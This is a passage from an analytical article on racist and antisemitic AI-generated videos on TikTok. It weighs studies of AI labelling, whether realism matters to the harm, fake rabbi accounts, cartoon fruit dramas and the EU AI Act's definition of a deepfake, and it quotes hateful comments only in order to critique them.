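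If TikTok removed more videos, it would also make more mistakes. It restored 7.5 million videos after another review in the same quarter, equal to about 4% of its removals. Some of the additional mistakes would probably affect people who post racist clips to criticise them, or Black users who joke about stereotypes of themselves, though TikTok allows both.

### Whether AI labels helped

TikTok requires users to disclose realistic AI-made scenes with its own AI label or with a caption, watermark or sticker. It can also add a label automatically when someone uses its AI effects or uploads a file with Content Credentials, a standard record of where a file came from.

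Much of the AI content on TikTok was unlabelled when the clips spread. On 16 and 26 June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues examined the top 30 TikTok search results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the results contained AI imagery. Of those, 58% had no label or other disclosure in the first collection and 41% had none in the second. Creators, rather than TikTok's automatic system, had added all but one of the labels. The sample covered only search results for a handful of topics, so the For You feed may have differed.

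By 2026 TikTok was adding many more AI labels itself. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube in late August. Creators had added 37% of the AI labels on TikTok, which suggests the platform had added most of the rest.

The researchers then examined 500 of the posts by hand. Among those they had found with keywords such as "war", "police" and "migrants", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. These 43 came from four platforms, so there were too few to calculate a reliable labelling rate for TikTok alone. Across the full sample of 500, the deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

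In a separate test on 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to the four platforms, with only the videos going to YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled | Google Gemini uploads | Gemini uploads labelled |
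|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) | 2 | 2 |
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) | 2 | 2 |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) | 2 | 2 |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) | 1 | 1 |

TikTok failed to label both files from OpenAI's tools, even though they carried Content Credentials. All four platforms labelled the one image and one video that the researchers made with Google's Gemini, but those files were made in 2026 and uploaded unedited, so the result can't show how TikTok would have handled a cropped Veo 3 clip in June 2025.

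Better AI labelling would not have solved the main problem, because a labelled clip that treats police shooting a Black man as a joke is still racist. TikTok can also still recommend it if no moderator has recognised the violation. Some of the posters Richards found had already advertised their use of AI in hashtags and usernames. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok, so there is little reason to think a label would have stopped the clips from spreading.

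## Does it matter whether hateful AI videos look real?

An AI label helps only with harm that depends on viewers mistaking a video for a real recording, such as a video of a fake riot that people believe happened. A clip that presents Black people as monkeys degrades them even if every viewer knows it was made with AI. A video has to look real to deceive people, but it is less clear how much realism adds to the harm of degrading them.

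### Deceiving viewers

A convincing fake is most dangerous just after an event, when few facts are public. For example, the arrest scene that TIME made with Veo 3 could have seemed to confirm a false rumour about the driver in Liverpool. People may act on such a clip hours before the police or journalists can debunk it, and many will never see the correction.

Google played down this danger in its technical report on Veo 3, arguing that errors in the model's videos marked them as fake. That is weak reassurance, because people watch these clips on small screens while scrolling and may miss the errors. The errors also become rarer as the models improve. In December 2025, Axios warned that AI fakes had become harder to spot than when they showed hands with seven fingers.

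Several of the fakes Axios described looked like news or phone footage. In one, Black women scream and pound on a door under a caption about a store being attacked. Another shows distraught Walmart employees of colour being loaded into a van belonging to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

Other videos were about SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor Americans buy food. During a government shutdown in 2025, when families were losing these benefits, several viral videos showed AI-generated Black women talking about how they abused theirs. The videos revived the stereotype of the "welfare queen", a Black woman who lives off public money. Some commenters celebrated the families' losses, and others seemed to turn against SNAP altogether.

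Realism made the stereotype more persuasive because the videos seemed to show real people admitting to welfare abuse, whereas a cartoon of a "welfare queen" is plainly the artist's accusation. Still, one user who shared a video acknowledged that it was fake and urged others to share it anyway, because it fitted the user's views about SNAP fraud, though people who saw it after it was reshared could have been deceived.

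Axios cited comments as evidence of the videos' influence but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. People who celebrate families losing food aid probably disliked the programme already.

### Degrading a group without deceiving anyone

Richards argued that discussion of AI and disinformation focuses too much on whether content is believable. She said "hateful messages don't need to look real" to entrench racist beliefs, and pointed to the long American history of anti-Black cartoons.

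That history supports part of her argument. Nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph, so cartoonists could spread contempt for Black people without deceiving anyone about an event. But Richards gave the history only one sentence, and the cartoons' existence doesn't show how much they created racist beliefs rather than expressed ones readers already held.

The comments she quoted are more direct evidence. Two viewers of the clip of monkeys in an Atlanta restaurant understood that the monkeys stood for Black people. One wrote that the animals had "all their mannerisms", and the other extended the joke to Walmart and other places that "this demographic frequents".

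The commenter who joked that even AI was tired of Black people knew that the airline clip was AI-generated. The joke treats AI as an unbiased observer that came to the same conclusion as a racist. A clip can therefore mislead people about where a stereotype came from even if nobody thinks the footage is real.

These comments show that a clip can convey a racist message without looking real, but not that it made anyone more racist. Viewers chose what to write after watching, and their comments don't measure what they believed before. Michael Huggins of Color of Change, a racial justice organisation, told Axios that a false image "still goes into their psyche" even when viewers know it is false, which is plausible but is his opinion.

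To test whether realism matters, researchers could randomly assign people to watch either a racist clip or a harmless one, in either a photorealistic or a cartoon version, and measure their attitudes a few weeks later. Comparing the racist clips with the harmless ones would show the effect of the message, and comparing the two racist versions would show whether realism made that effect worse. Neither Richards nor Axios reported evidence of this kind.

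In a review of earlier work, Rijsbosch and colleagues cited findings that labeling content as AI-generated does not cancel its negative effects and can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. These findings concern AI content in general, so they are only indirect evidence about racist caricature.

Some of the harm doesn't depend on changing anyone's beliefs. A Black user who sees the restaurant clip in her feed, with approving comments underneath, is insulted even if every commenter was already racist.

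### Fake rabbis

In 2026, TikTok had a popular trend of each kind: fake rabbis, who needed to look real, and cartoon fruit, which did not.

The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *AI-Generated “Rabbi” Accounts on TikTok Disseminating Antisemitic Tropes* (2026) identified 49 accounts fronted by AI-generated rabbis, with a combined total of more than 950,000 followers and 10 million likes. The rabbis offered supposed insider Jewish wisdom about money, including financial loopholes and claims that Jews control industries. Like the SNAP videos, these videos presented the stereotype as a confession. The campaign group warned that this gives viewers an excuse, because they can say that Jews themselves are admitting it.

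The excuse no longer works once viewers know that the rabbi is fake, so a clear AI label should do more good here than on a clip of monkeys in a restaurant. It would not remove all the harm, because the rabbis' large noses and displays of wealth, which the group also noted, are antisemitic caricature even when the video is labeled.

The group analysed only 24 videos, from four of the accounts. It inferred that the campaign was organised from the videos' similar wording and themes, but TikTok users often copy whatever is popular, which could produce the same pattern. Some makers may just want money. Community Magazine's *AI-Generated Rabbi from Brooklyn Misleads Tens Of Thousands Online* described another fake, "Rabbi Menachem Goldberg", whose inspirational messages typically ended with a pitch for e-books and other paid products. The campaign group warned that the videos radicalise young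 people and incite violence, but it did not measure either effect.

People posed as rabbis online before AI video made it easy. *Operation My Fellow Jews* (Fagan, 2021) describes how users of the anonymous message board 4chan created dozens of fake Twitter accounts in 2019, many in the names of invented rabbis. Twitter soon suspended the accounts. AI video lets an impersonator add a convincing face and voice.

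### Cartoon fruit

The fruit trend began in late February 2026 with a TikTok video about a strawberry who cheats on her strawberry husband with an eggplant, according to the Daily Dot's *AI slop videos of cheating fruit are taking over TikTok*. One episode of a fruit parody of the dating show *Love Island* drew 39 million views in two weeks, according to The Standard's *AI generated Fruit Love Island takes TikTok by storm*. That is more views than all the Media Matters clips combined.

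Most of those views may have been of silly, harmless videos. In *Unethical brain rot*, Shafiabady and Dicke listed racist attitudes and the sexual assault of female characters among the storylines. The OECD also recorded the trend as an AI incident, under the title *AI-Generated TikTok Videos Spread Sexist and Racist Stereotypes*, but the entry is a short AI-written summary that describes no particular video.

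For *I Was Scrolling and Then I Saw a Pregnant Strawberry*, Riccio (2026) annotated 137 of these dramas, from 61 accounts, that appeared in her own Instagram feed between mid-March and late April. The main female character came off badly in 73.7% of them, compared with 33.6% for the main male character. Pregnancy featured in 31.4% of the videos, and in about two thirds of those (roughly 28), the baby's appearance revealed the mother's affair.

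Riccio argued that this plot has a racial logic, because viewers can see at a glance that the baby does not belong. She connected it to old fears about racial mixing, but cautioned that audiences in different countries may read it differently. In another story, the fruit colours are less likely to be a coincidence. A brown strawberry who has painted himself red all his life is exposed when his wife has twins, one red and one brown, and the couple then mistreat the brown child. A story can depict prejudice without approving of it, though, and Riccio's summary does not make clear whether this video approves.

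Instagram's algorithm selected Riccio's videos for one user, so her percentages show that sexist plots were common in what she saw but do not describe the whole trend. She also argued that the cute style helps disturbing stories get past moderation, a process she called "aesthetic laundering". She did not test this by comparing how platforms treated cute and realistic versions of the same story, and several videos and accounts disappeared during her study for reasons she did not know.

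### The defence that it is a joke

Some viewers no doubt take these clips as absurd comedy and think no less of anyone afterwards. Laughing at a monkey in a wig doesn't make someone a committed racist, and some viewers may not recognize the racist reference.

But calling the restaurant clip a joke doesn't remove the insult, because the joke works only if the audience connects the monkeys with Black people. The defence also depends on whom a joke mocks. It is strongest for the clip of the officers eating doughnuts, which some viewers could have taken as satire of racist police. Richards quoted no comments on that clip, so it is unclear how viewers understood it. The defence is much weaker for the watermelon-fishing clip, because the Black woman is the butt of the joke.

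Humour can also help hateful content stay online. CyberWell collected 307 antisemitic AI posts from January 2025 to February 2026, which had over 30 million views in total. Platforms removed 63.5% of them. The posts that stayed up typically relied on mockery, coded language or disclaimers such as "#satire", and posts about the Holocaust often ridiculed it rather than denying it. TikTok removed 88.2% of the posts found there, the highest rate of any platform in the study. CyberWell cautioned that the set contained an unusual amount of violent content, which platforms remove more readily, and that many violent posts drew hundreds of thousands or millions of views before they were removed.

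A cartoon style may make cruelty easier to enjoy. In *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot*, Pugnana (2026) examined videos in which cute fruit and vegetables torture and dismember each other. She quoted another writer's explanation that "the absurdity creates distance", which lets viewers enjoy the drama without feeling complicit. A commenter on one of these videos wrote "POTATO SUPREMACY", a play on white supremacy. Pugnana warned that this material could draw young people towards extremism, but she relied on selected examples and did not follow any viewers over time.

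### What the EU counts as a deepfake

The European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. It defines these as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how to apply that definition.

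"Existing" in the definition also covers invented people and events, as long as they could plausibly exist or have existed. The definition excludes scenes that defy nature and could not mislead anyone, such as the Commission's example of elephants driving cars. Photorealism makes a video more likely to count, but the test is whether the video could mislead its foreseeable audience, including children and people who know little about AI. A video can meet that test even if its maker did not intend to deceive.

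The Commission did not discuss the TikTok clips, but some of its examples closely resemble them. The table shows how the definition would probably apply to the clips.

| Video | Closest guidance from the Commission | Probably a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey fleeing a crashed car | Elephants driving cars are too unrealistic | No |
| Monkey chatting about an arrest warrant | Talking mice in a cheese advert do not count | No |
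| Cartoon fruit drama | Talking mice in a cheese advert do not count | No |
| Black women describing SNAP abuse | Realistic AI-generated people count as "persons" | Yes |
| Fake rabbi | Realistic AI-generated people count as "persons" | Yes |
| Concentration-camp video diary | Realistic Holocaust scenes on social media count | Yes |

The camp diary is the least certain of these, because no prisoner could have filmed a video diary in the 1940s, though a child might not know that. The European Commission also specified that realistic Holocaust scenes on social media do not qualify for the lighter disclosure rule for art and satire, so the maker could not avoid a full label by calling the video a joke.

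The disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2026, over a year after the Media Matters clips appeared. It also leaves a large gap because, as Rijsbosch and colleagues pointed out, it exempts people who post for purely personal reasons. Someone who posts racist videos to earn sales commissions may count as a professional, but someone who posts them for fun probably does not. A separate rule requires companies such as Google to put machine-readable marks in everything their generators produce, including videos of talking monkeys, but viewers can't see those marks.

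The EU could extend the disclosure duty to obvious caricatures, but this would achieve little, since viewers can already tell that a clip of monkeys rampaging through an airliner is fake. Whether such a clip should stay online depends on hate-speech law and the platform's rules. The European Commission stated that a label should not affect whether content is illegal, so marking unlawful hate speech as AI-generated does not make it lawful. The platform decides whether to keep clips that are degrading but lawful, and TikTok's rules already prohibit comparing people to animals because of their race.
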